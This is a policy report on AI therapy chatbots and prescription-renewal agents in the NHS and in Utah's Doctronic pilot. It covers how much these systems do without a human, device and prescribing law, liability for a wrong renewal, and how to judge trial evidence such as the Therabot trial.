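# AI Agents for Therapy and Prescribing in Public Health Systems: Safety Assurance and the Influence of Investors

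## What these systems do and why health services want them

AI systems for therapy and prescribing take over work that clinicians normally do: providing a course of psychological treatment, renewing a prescription, or writing a first one. Some are chatbots that only answer questions. Others are AI agents, software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in steps, such as questioning a patient and then sending a prescription to a pharmacy. Licensing bodies and regulators decide whether a company may offer such a service, and publicly funded systems, such as the National Health Service (NHS) in Britain or Medicare and Medicaid in the United States, decide whether to pay for it.

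In England, much of the activity concerns NHS Talking Therapies, the free national programme for anxiety and depression. In the United States, Utah has let companies try AI prescription renewals under a temporary exemption from licensing rules, and it has published more of its reasoning and contracts than any other state.

### Six kinds of product

People use general chatbots for comfort, although the makers did not build them as treatment. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, a guide for primary care doctors, that patients may mistake the output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy. No health service selects or supervises this use. It matters to health authorities mainly because patients on waiting lists may turn to chatbots.

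Scripted therapy apps use replies and exercises that people wrote or approved beforehand. Atkinson (2024) classed Wysa, an app used in the NHS, as scripted at the time because human therapists had drafted or approved its interactions. A buyer can in principle read everything such an app might tell a patient, and the usual failure is a reply that doesn't address what the patient said. Some products are only partly scripted. Digital Health's *AI-guided mental health tool piloted at GP surgeries* (2025) reported that three surgeries were piloting MindBay, which uses AI to adapt the wording of its sessions while clinicians fix the clinical content.

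Intake and triage assistants collect a self-referral, put standard questions to the patient and pass the answers to staff. They do not treat anyone, but they are easily confused with products that do. *Participant Information Sheet* (Varsani and Main), a document for patients in a study of Wysa, describes one brand that covers a support chatbot, a referral assistant and computerised therapy. HTN (2025) reported that one NHS trust's website introduced its referral chatbot as an "emotionally intelligent" app that draws on meditation, yoga and behavioural techniques. An official who knows only which brand a service uses therefore knows little about what the software does there.

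Generative therapy systems write a new reply to each message, usually to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment based on the idea that thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. Patients learn to notice unhelpful thoughts, check them against the evidence, and gradually do the things that fear or low mood has led them to avoid, with exercises between sessions. Limbic Care, from the British company Limbic, is a generative therapy system. It can respond to what the patient wrote, which a scripted system often cannot, but nobody reads the reply before the patient does.

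Renewal agents authorise a further supply of a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose. Utah has admitted two of these agents to a scheme run by its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office says Doctronic's agent covers nearly 200 common medicines and Legion's covers only maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as SSRIs for depression. A separate Utah pilot now permits agents to issue initial prescriptions. This is a larger job, because the agent must decide whether the patient has the condition, whether it needs a drug, and which one, instead of relying on an earlier diagnosis and choice of drug.

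### How much the software does alone

These products differ in how far a decision progresses before a human sees it, and an authority can learn more from this difference than from the label "AI".

| Step | What the software does | Who settles the individual case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Explains symptoms and possible treatments | The patient, with or without a clinician | Doctronic's free health chatbot |
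| Suggesting | Gathers information and offers an assessment | A clinician | Limbic Access, a referral chatbot |
| Acting under supervision | Makes a decision that waits for approval | A clinician, by approving or refusing it | Doctronic's renewals in their first phase |
| Acting alone | Makes a decision that takes effect at once | The software | Limbic Care's replies to patients |

Limbic Care is in the last row because it offers CBT "in the moment" at any hour, and a clinician cannot realistically approve each reply before it reaches the patient. A prescription, by contrast, can wait in a queue until a doctor reviews it. A therapist can assign courses in Limbic Care and read the patient's records, but supervision of a therapy chatbot mostly happens after the replies are sent, even where a service describes the product as clinician-led.

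The same product can also move along the scale over time. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, a physician checks prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the physician checks the renewals afterwards. The agent is autonomous from that point, meaning that it acts on individual cases without a human approving each one first. About three months after launch, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot was still in its first phase.

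### A therapy session

Suppose a woman with panic attacks is waiting for treatment and opens Limbic Care late one evening. Limbic's entry on the Digital Marketplace, the British government's online catalogue for public buyers, lists the app's functions but not the rules behind them, so the exact sequence of steps here is a plausible reconstruction.

The app first collects a patient's scores on standard questionnaires for depression (PHQ-9), anxiety (GAD-7) and how far the problem disrupts work and social life. She then writes that she fled a supermarket because she was sure her heart was about to stop. The software has to separate the events, thoughts and feelings in that message. It also has to decide whether the message points to danger, such as self-harm or, in this case, a real heart problem. If it finds no danger, it picks and words an exercise, such as weighing the evidence for the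 thought or planning a short return to the shop. When she answers, it decides whether to continue, try something else or stop.

Finally, the app ranks patients by risk on a clinical dashboard for staff, so an error about danger early in the conversation can also push her down the list they review. If she is still on the waiting list, she may not yet have a therapist who would notice that something was wrong.

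### A prescription renewal

The Doctronic agreement sets out the renewal process in much more detail. For example, a man may need to renew his prescription for amlodipine, a common blood pressure tablet on the approved list. He learns that he is dealing with AI, and an outside company verifies his identity. He photographs the pill bottle, and the software reads the label, identifies the medicine and dose, and checks whether the name matches his. If it cannot do this, the process ends with an apology and a support address.

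Next the software queries Surescripts, an American network that carries prescription records. A newer prescription with a different dose or schedule triggers escalation, meaning that the case passes to a human clinician. Otherwise eight checks follow:

1. the exact medicine, dose, frequency and route
2. the condition it treats
3. whether it is working
4. new side effects
5. interactions with other medicines and supplements
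6. recent changes in health, including whether he has had the right laboratory tests
7. allergies
8. symptoms linked to the drug or the condition

The software then decides whether a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply is appropriate under clinical guidelines or whether the case needs a doctor. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back. The patient can ask for a human at any point.

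Most of the answers in those eight checks come from the patient. The office acknowledged this weakness in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A dispensing record lacks blood pressure trends, kidney results and new diagnoses, and it can show a prescription as active after a hospital doctor has stopped the drug. An agent can therefore complete every step correctly and still renew a drug the patient should no longer take.

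### Waits and shortages

Health services are considering these products because they are short of staff, although the headline figures for England do not show where the waiting happens. Talking Therapies comfortably meets its national waiting-time targets. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026* (2026) reports that, of the 58,029 referrals that finished treatment that month, 85.2% had waited less than six weeks (the target is 75%) and 97.7% had waited 18 weeks or less (the target is 95%). There were 158,140 new referrals in the same month.

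That measure stops at the first attended session and leaves out everyone who dropped out or is still waiting. In 2021/22, patients waited an average of 21 days for a first treatment and another 50 for the second, PoliticsHome reported. The current length of the second wait is unclear because NHS England has found a fault in its measure of days between treatments and advises against using it. At the end of 2025, 118,988 open referrals were still without a first appointment, according to *Mental Health Services*, a written answer to Parliament by the health minister Ahmed (2026).

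*Use of AI in Talking Therapies* (2026), a freedom-of-information reply from BNSSG ICB, the board that plans and funds NHS care around Bristol, gives waiting times for February 2026. The wait for high-intensity CBT was two months for a daytime slot, nine for an evening one and twelve for a patient who needed an interpreter. SilverCloud, a digital CBT programme, had a six-week wait, probably because staff support the people who use it. A chatbot that works only in English would not help the patients who need an interpreter, who wait longest.

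The longest waits are outside Talking Therapies. The NHS Alliance's *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) shows that 2.26 million people had an open referral to mental health services in April 2026, the highest number on record. Children and young people still waiting for a first contact had waited a median of 328 days, and 189,509 adults with serious mental illness were waiting for a second contact. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Summary Report* shows that, at the end of 2025, 30.6% of open children's referrals had gone more than two years without an intervention such as treatment or a care plan. A product for adults with mild or moderate anxiety cannot shorten these queues directly. It might free some staff, but that claim needs its own evidence.

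In the United States, 137 million people lived in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals on 31 December 2025, according to KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*. Those areas had 27.3% of the provision they needed and would require 6,800 more practitioners. An area generally qualifies only when it has at least 30,000 people for each psychiatrist, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. For primary care, which handles most routine prescription renewals, KFF's *Primary Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* reports that shortages affect 92.3 million people and that 15,604 more practitioners are needed. An advocacy group estimates that nearly half of Americans with a mental health condition receive no treatment, according to BenefitsPRO's *Only four states meet more than half of mental health care demand* (2026).

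Utah's mental health shortage areas have 50.8% of the provision they need, the second-highest share of any state with data. Shortage therefore doesn't explain why Utah went first, though it helps to explain why governments want these systems.

### Why the untreated patient counts

Comparing an AI system with a good clinician who has time to spare leaves out the people who would otherwise have seen nobody. Rethink Mental Illness warns in *How long are NHS mental health waiting lists?* that people's mental health can deteriorate while they wait. The Utah office cites estimates that link missed or irregular medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year, and argues that any safety analysis must count the harm that better access prevents.

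The principle is sound, but the number needs careful interpretation. People also stop taking medicines because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness, and faster renewals fix none of these. Some patients can also get their medicine without an AI system, since Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many medicines and telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met.

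Whether an agent reduces total harm depends on the share of its users, *p*, who would otherwise have gone untreated. Let *u*, *a* and *c* be the rates of serious harm when patients go untreated, use the agent or see a clinician. If the agent is riskier than a clinician but safer than no treatment, it reduces total harm only when *p* is greater than (*a* − *c*) / (*u* − *c*). With invented rates of 5% untreated, 1% with the agent and 0.5% with a clinician, the threshold is about 11%. At those rates, the agent reduces harm if one in five users would have gone untreated, but increases it if only one in twenty would have, because it then draws too many people away from better care.

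No authority can yet do this calculation for Utah. The office acknowledges in its memorandum that it cannot characterise safety and effectiveness with confidence, partly because it does not know how the people who choose the service differ from everyone else. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, which suggests that *p* could be substantial but gives little information about who signs up.

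### Permitting a service and buying one

Utah has permitted Doctronic's service but has not bought it. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can "adjust how an existing rule applies" to one product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the field. The state licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules for twelve months. The agreement disclaims any endorsement, and Doctronic needs approval to mention the agreement in advertising. Patients pay the company themselves, at $4 per renewal according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the American law firm Dinsmore.

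English NHS bodies spend public money on these systems. Midlands Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust is paying £120,895.50 over three years for Limbic Access, after a two-year pilot, according to the procurement notice in Stotles' *Talking Therapies Self-Referral Chatbot*. NHS Greater Manchester's *FOI 2026/1743* (2026) gives the cost of SilverCloud as £590,356.77. Public bodies can also buy Limbic Care, which is listed in a catalogue at £16.50 to £20 a unit, but the listing is not permission to use it and does not show how many have bought it.

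An authority that permits a service has to ask whether the risk to willing customers is tolerable and who is responsible for harm. An authority that buys the service also has to ask whether the money would do more good if spent on therapists' salaries, whether the product reaches the patients who wait longest, and what happens to people who refuse it. A patient whose local service offers a chatbot or a nine-month wait has much less choice than a customer who can decline a $4 renewal.

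### How far the NHS uses these tools

In June 2026 four NHS bodies answered nearly identical freedom-of-information requests about AI in Talking Therapies. NHS Greater Manchester's *FOI 2026/1791* (2026) and Gloucestershire Health and Care NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of AI in NHS Talking Therapy* (2026) reported no use. Gloucestershire had 1,325 people waiting for a first appointment. The Bristol board was still exploring an AI note-taker for therapists. North East and North Cumbria ICB (2026) reported that three of its providers use AI at referral, as "digital front doors".

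The companies' figures look much larger. Limbic says it has served 45% of Talking Therapies services and delivered assessments for more than 500,000 patients. Health Tech Digital, in a promotional article, credits Wysa's referral assistant with 178,000 patients across 31 services since 2022. These figures are compatible with the smaller ones if most of the use is at intake and "has served" includes former customers. Neither set shows how many patients receive treatment from generative AI. *An evaluation of the use of automated chatbots* covers two chatbots that one provider made available to 4,329 patients between referral and assessment, one to prepare them for therapy and one to coach them through a problem.

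The replies also show a gap in oversight. Neither the Bristol board nor the North East board holds figures on how many patients have interacted with AI, and both refer the question to the providers they pay. The North East board added that providers may also use AI for administrative tasks, though its contracts do not require this. It is also unclear what counts as AI, since Greater Manchester reports none while paying for a digital therapy programme.

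Neither the English replies nor the Utah pilot provides an example of a publicly funded system that lets AI prescribe alone. The English replies concern only talking therapy. In the Utah pilot, patients pay for the service themselves, and a clinician was still authorising every renewal at the last published update. One state and one therapy programme are too small a sample to rule out such a system elsewhere. An official who hears of a precedent should ask who pays for it and whether a clinician still approves each prescription.

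## Deciding which law applies and who answers for harm

A health authority can have valid permission for an AI system and still use it unlawfully, because several kinds of law apply at once. Device law covers the product, practice law covers the treatment of patients, medicines law covers prescribing, and liability law determines who pays when a patient is hurt. For example, the agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic relaxes only state rules, and the company is still responsible for getting any federal permit it needs.

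### Whether the product is a medical device

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, software generally becomes a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is therefore a device, while a nearly identical one sold for everyday stress may not be, even if depressed people use both in the same way.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts mental health software into three groups, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Some software is not a device, some performs low-risk functions for which the agency chooses not to enforce its device rules, and the rest needs FDA review before sale. At the November 2025 meeting that the summary covers, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that existing rules deal with the main risks of wellness products such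 as the company's app, Ash. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research, challenged the general case for a wellness category, arguing that wellness and treatment overlap because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

Zuckerman's objection is especially strong for a public health service, which would offer the app to people who have already sought help for depression or anxiety. Before buying, an authority should get the maker's intended purpose in writing and compare it with the planned use. If the maker describes a wellness product and the service plans to treat patients with it, the authority should not buy it.

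There is a good argument that an agent that authorises prescription renewals without a clinician reading the case is a medical device under federal law. Congress exempted some decision-support software from device law, but only where it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, point out that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on such software also assumes a supervised clinical setting. A state can waive its own licensing rules for these agents, but it cannot exempt them from federal device law.

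### What the FDA has done about generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice does not bind the agency, met on 6 November 2025 and considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. By then, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none used generative AI for a mental health condition.

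FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that committee members wanted a clinician to first evaluate the patient fully, including for physical causes such as a metabolic condition, and agree on a plan in case symptoms get worse. They said the app could include a single button for reaching emergency help, and that its label should make clear that it is not a human therapist and describe its intended use, limits and evidence. They also wanted a common scale for how autonomous a device is and how much its errors matter, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars.

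The FDA then made the imaginary product riskier in steps. First, patients could buy it without a prescription, then it diagnosed depression itself, and finally it diagnosed and treated several conditions in people who had only reported feeling sad. The committee was more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. It asked for long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, and suggested that makers might have to show that the autonomous version works as well as one with human involvement. For children, it wanted separate development for each age group and large controlled trials. An authority can ask a supplier for all of this without waiting for the FDA.

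Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorised AI devices on the FDA's list at 29 September 2026 in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a status page published by an app maker. None was generative AI for mental health. In July the agency cleared Motivista for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but it is not conversational AI. An official who hears that "digital therapy is FDA-cleared" should therefore ask which product the clearance covers.

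On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, asking for views on risk assessment, evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). That is close to the scale the committee had requested. An agent that renews vitamin D prescriptions and one that renews blood thinner prescriptions could be equally independent, but errors by the second would be much more dangerous. The Chamber supports the approach but warns that a badly calibrated version could delay access and discourage investment.

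Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that patients, providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. A discussion paper imposes no duties, so a supplier cannot yet claim to comply with it. Suppliers may also have a quicker route to patients. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a federal pilot that lets suppliers provide such devices to patients first and prove their safety later. This is a second-hand account, so an authority should ask any supplier that relies on the pilot for its acceptance letter and the conditions attached.

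### Who may treat and prescribe in the United States

States license clinicians and define what counts as practising medicine or therapy. Software that needs FDA authorisation to be sold would also need a state's permission to practise there.

Some states have used this power to ban AI therapy. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. Therapists may use AI for administrative and some supporting tasks, but it may not make therapeutic decisions alone or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. A Nevada law from the same year bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care.

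These laws already affect products. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* said in November 2026 that its free chatbot could not respond to mental, emotional or behavioural health concerns in Illinois or Nevada, although residents could still book one of its doctors. A product like Limbic Care would probably be unlawful in Illinois however good its trial results were. The bans protect patients from untested treatment, but they are easier to enforce against products sold as therapy than against the general chatbots that people use for comfort anyway. A state considering a ban should therefore ask where the affected patients would go instead.

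Federal law also applies to prescribing. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a pharmacy to have a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug, and software has no licence. Doctronic issues every renewal in the name of a licensed doctor, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal", so the name is not evidence that a doctor looked at the case. Its terms treat each renewal as the practice of medicine by the named doctor.

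The Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would remove the need for this arrangement. It would let an AI system count as a prescribing practitioner if state law authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. Each state could therefore still refuse. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

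Even within one state, officials can disagree about who has authority over an AI pilot. In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state's AI office to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing that the board was best placed to judge whether a prescription renewal meets the standard of care. The office refused. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) predicts similar disputes in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which also run regulatory sandboxes like Utah's. Before a pilot launches, a state should decide whether its medical board can stop it or only object.

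### How Medicare and Medicaid could pay

Since 2025 Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has paid clinicians for supplying certain FDA-cleared digital devices as part of mental health treatment. It cannot pay for generative therapy this way until the FDA clears a product. The FDA said at the November meeting that it was working with the Medicare agency to expand coverage of digital behavioural health devices, while the head of one start-up complained that the route to payment was unclear.

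Medicare's ACCESS model, a ten-year test scheduled to begin in July 2026, pays enrolled providers to manage chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. Full payment depends on patients' results instead of the number of appointments, and providers can choose how much of the work to give to software. This could reward useful automation, but a provider also keeps more of the money if it replaces therapists with a cheaper product and still meets the targets. Anyone judging such a scheme needs to know how many patients dropped out and how often a human intervened, as well as the average improvement.

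Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, varies by state, and a state that permits an AI service need not cover it.

### Device law in Britain and the European Union

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Devices fall into class I, IIa, IIb or III, in order of increasing risk. The maker of an ordinary class I device can declare for itself that the product complies, while devices in higher classes need an assessment by an outside body. British rules still derive from an older EU directive that leaves much software in class I, and the MHRA plans to move more of it into higher classes.

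In February 2025 the MHRA published guidance on when digital mental health products count as medical devices and which class they belong in. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers and regulators work out how to test AI devices. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. None of this replaces the certificate for a particular product. An NHS buyer should check that the certificate names the function it is buying, not just the brand.

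The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter about software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A developer would struggle to justify class IIa for a therapy chatbot that could miss a suicidal patient.

The EU's AI Act adds duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, for medical devices that need an outside assessment. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028, so a buyer should check the amended text before writing either date into a contract. Medical device law applies in the meantime.

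### Who may prescribe outside the United States

Permission to sell a device does not include permission to prescribe. The rules in Britain, the EU and China all assume a human prescriber.

| Place | Who may prescribe | What this means for a renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Doctors, dentists and other professionals listed in the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, such as specially trained nurses and pharmacists | It can prepare a renewal, but a listed professional must issue it |
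| European Union | National law decides, and the EU's cross-border rules define a prescription as one from a member of a regulated health profession | An agent's own prescription would not qualify for recognition in another member state |
| China | The treating doctor, under national rules for internet healthcare issued in 2022 | The rules expressly forbid the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically |

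An NHS body therefore cannot copy the later phases of Utah's pilot by contract alone, because the government would first have to change medicines law. The NHS body could still use an agent to gather information and draft renewals for a pharmacist to approve. China's rule shows that a country can encourage AI in medicine and still reserve prescribing decisions for doctors.

### Federal certification or state licensing

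Some researchers want a national licence for clinical AI in the United States. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published one plan in *JAMA* in April 2026, and Bergman explained it in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developer fees. An AI system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the medical licensing exam and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work in a clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would receive a licence for defined tasks in that setting, renewable every year or two.

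The main argument for this plan is consistency. States were considering more than 250 bills on AI. Eric Bressman, who has also proposed licensing AI like a clinician, told the institute that the patchwork of state laws will grow while Congress and the FDA stay silent. Companies could also start in whichever state requires the least evidence. A president cannot fix this by executive order, since only Congress can override state law.

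However, a national certificate could reassure people too much. An agent that passes an exam of medical knowledge can still renew the wrong drug if it cannot see a patient's blood results. Bergman partly agrees, warning that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen told the FDA's November meeting that companies may use federal authorisation to defend themselves against patients who seek compensation. Abrams also wanted Congress to fund reviews to reduce industry's influence, which counts against funding a new office through developer fees.

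The case for state licensing is that states already decide who may practise and can discipline those who practise badly. They can also run a small trial, learn from it and stop it, while Congress may take years to act. Bressman accepts sandboxes as one way to move faster, but wants states to set clear standards instead of letting developers set the terms. In Utah, for example, Doctronic itself proposed the safety protocol attached to the state's agreement. A small state office may also lack the staff to test a company's claims, and other states cannot assume that a trial's results apply to their own patients.

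The two approaches can work together. Bergman proposes that the federal government certify competence and the states handle supervision, enforcement and coverage rules. This seems the better division, because fifty separate exams would waste effort, while supervision depends on local clinics and pharmacies. The plan would also make federal certification binding on the states, so Congress would need to ensure that a state that finds patients coming to harm can suspend a certified system without waiting for the federal government to act.

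### Following one wrong renewal

Suppose Doctronic's agent renews sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug on Utah's approved list, for a man whose last blood test showed dangerously high potassium. The result is in his hospital's records, which the agent cannot see. The agent asks whether he has had his tests, and he truthfully says yes. He takes the drug and is hospitalized with an abnormal heart rhythm.

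Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises "When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription", an article about such cases by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (August 2026). They write that when a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient can turn to a named clinician with a licence, a supervising board and an insurer, whereas an automated renewal spreads responsibility across the developer, a contracted doctor, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient. They also identify the fault in this example: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

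The man might first sue the developer, arguing that the agent should have refused to renew the drug without seeing the result. Drug makers can often meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescriber, whom American courts call a "learned intermediary". Etkin and Joralemon argue that this protection disappears when AI advises a patient directly, because no clinician stands between them. Their analysis excludes renewal agents, and Doctronic does not fit their argument neatly because a doctor is named on the prescription but may never have read the case. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled the company's responsibility, mostly because no one has yet brought the question to court.

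The named doctor may be easier to hold liable. When AI only suggests a decision, most legal experts hold the human professional responsible, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. Doctronic's terms extend that responsibility to renewals the doctor never saw. Utah's licensing division has promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, but this does not block a malpractice claim. The doctor could therefore owe compensation for a decision they never read but face no professional penalty for not reading it, which gives them a poor incentive to check.

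Doctronic must hold the state's AI office and licensing division harmless, meaning that it covers claims against them that arise from the pilot. It can pay those claims only as far as its insurance and assets allow, so another state copying the clause should check both.

The pharmacy would be harder to blame in this case. The pharmacist can send an AI renewal back, but probably cannot see the potassium result either. A claim would be stronger if the pharmacy's own records contained a warning, such as a recent prescription for potassium supplements.

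### What the patient agrees to

The *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper reports that Doctronic's terms deny any doctor-patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a March 2026 summary from Stanford Law School, also says the terms disclaimed liability.

The first criticism no longer holds for renewals. A June 2026 version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* states that a doctor-patient relationship exists, and the November version repeats it. The article may describe earlier terms, or those for the free chatbot. Both versions limit most claims about the chatbot to $200 or six months of payments, whichever is greater, but exempt renewals from that limit.

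The other two criticisms still apply in part. Doctronic caps its total liability for renewals at its insurance limits but does not give the amount in its terms. The terms refer to the company's "aggregate liability", which could mean that all injured patients share one sum. A shared cap would matter more for software than for a single doctor, because one software fault can affect everyone taking the same drug.

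Arbitration remains the default too. Patients cannot join a class action, though they can use a small claims court. They can opt out by writing to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of first registering or agreeing to the terms. Someone who signed up for the free chatbot months before needing a renewal may have missed the deadline.

The company says it holds a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, and Utah's agreement preserves every legal remedy available to an injured patient. The man in the example therefore has a claim, and an insurer may pay it. The agreement prevents the state's waiver from removing his rights, but he could still give up a court hearing by clicking "I agree". An authority could protect patients further by banning compulsory arbitration for injuries and reading the insurance policy, including its exclusions, before launch.

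The terms also let Doctronic seek to recover its costs from a patient who knowingly gave false or materially incomplete information, or who materially breached the terms. The man answered honestly, and the company cannot recover for its own negligence, so he should not have to pay. However, the terms also forbid "incorrect" information, and a sick person could easily read that as a reason not to complain.

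### Who keeps the record

To prove his claim, the man needs to know what the agent asked, what he answered and why it approved the drug. Utah normally requires telehealth providers to create and keep medical records and make them available to patients. The agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from this duty, although the company promises to log every decision point for review. The evidence may therefore exist, but the man may have no clear right to see it under state telehealth rules. Federal privacy law may still entitle him to a copy, since the agreement does not waive that law.

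The exemption can affect his care as well as his lawsuit. If his regular doctor doesn't know about the renewal, perhaps nobody will notice that he is still taking the drug. An authority could require the company to give each patient a copy of the questions, answers and reasons and, with the patient's consent, to send it to their usual doctor. That would cost little, because the software already produces the information.

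### When therapy causes the harm

A patient harmed by a therapy chatbot may have no named clinician to sue. Etkin and Joralemon report that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court ruled in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a defective design claim, despite the company's disclaimers. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeal court could consider the ruling, so other courts may disagree. If they follow it, a supplier could not escape such claims simply by telling users that its chatbot is not a therapist.

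In England, a patient harmed by a chatbot in NHS care would normally claim against the NHS body responsible for the treatment. That body would then have to recover the money from the supplier, and might have to pay the rest itself if the contract caps the supplier's liability at the price of the software.

According to *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, EU law does not adjust liability to the level of autonomy that a maker declares when certifying a device. A new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and will let injured people claim without proving that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so two patients using different versions of the same chatbot could have different rights. A buyer in the EU should record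 when the supplier placed each version on the market.

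## Judging whether AI therapy helps patients

A therapy chatbot can be lawful, insured and popular without helping patients more than a workbook would. Depression and anxiety often ease without treatment, and people tend to seek help when they feel at their worst. Many would therefore feel better a month later whatever a service offered them, so improvement among an app's users is weak evidence that the app caused it. A commissioner, the official who decides what care a public body pays for, needs to know how similar people fared without the app.

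### What to ask of a trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the product, so the groups should be alike in everything else, including how motivated they are. Seven questions bring out most of what a commissioner needs to know about one:

1. What did the comparison group get? Beating no treatment is much easier than beating a therapist.
2. How long did the researchers follow people? Depression often returns, so a good result at four weeks may not last.
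3. Did participants know which treatment they had? People who know they have the new app may expect to feel better and score themselves accordingly.
4. How many dropped out, and from which group? If people whom the app didn't help stop answering, the average among the rest looks too good.
5. Who measured the outcome? Patients fill in the usual questionnaires, such as the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, themselves. An interviewer who doesn't know which treatment they had is a useful check.
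6. Who paid, and do the researchers stand to profit from the product?
7. Which version of the software did people use?

The last question matters more for software than for most treatments, because a supplier can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues tested Limbic Care in June and July 2024 and published the results in January 2026, in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. They write that the app runs on fixed versions of its language models, so a buyer can ask whether the version on sale is the one tested and, if not, how Limbic checked the new one.

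### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a generative therapy chatbot that Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire has been developing since 2019. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025), published in *NEJM AI*, reports the first randomised trial of Therabot. Supporters of AI therapy cite this trial more readily than any other evidence.

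The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Of these, 142 had symptoms of major depression, 116 had symptoms of generalised anxiety and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder, with many people in more than one category. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist control group, which received no treatment until the trial ended. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Of those given the app, 95% tried it, and on average they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours on it in the first four weeks.

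After four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27, had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waitlist group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22. Researchers usually convert such differences into an effect size, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect size calculated from the raw figures is about 0.58 at four weeks and 0.62 at eight, although the trial's own statistical model gives larger estimates.

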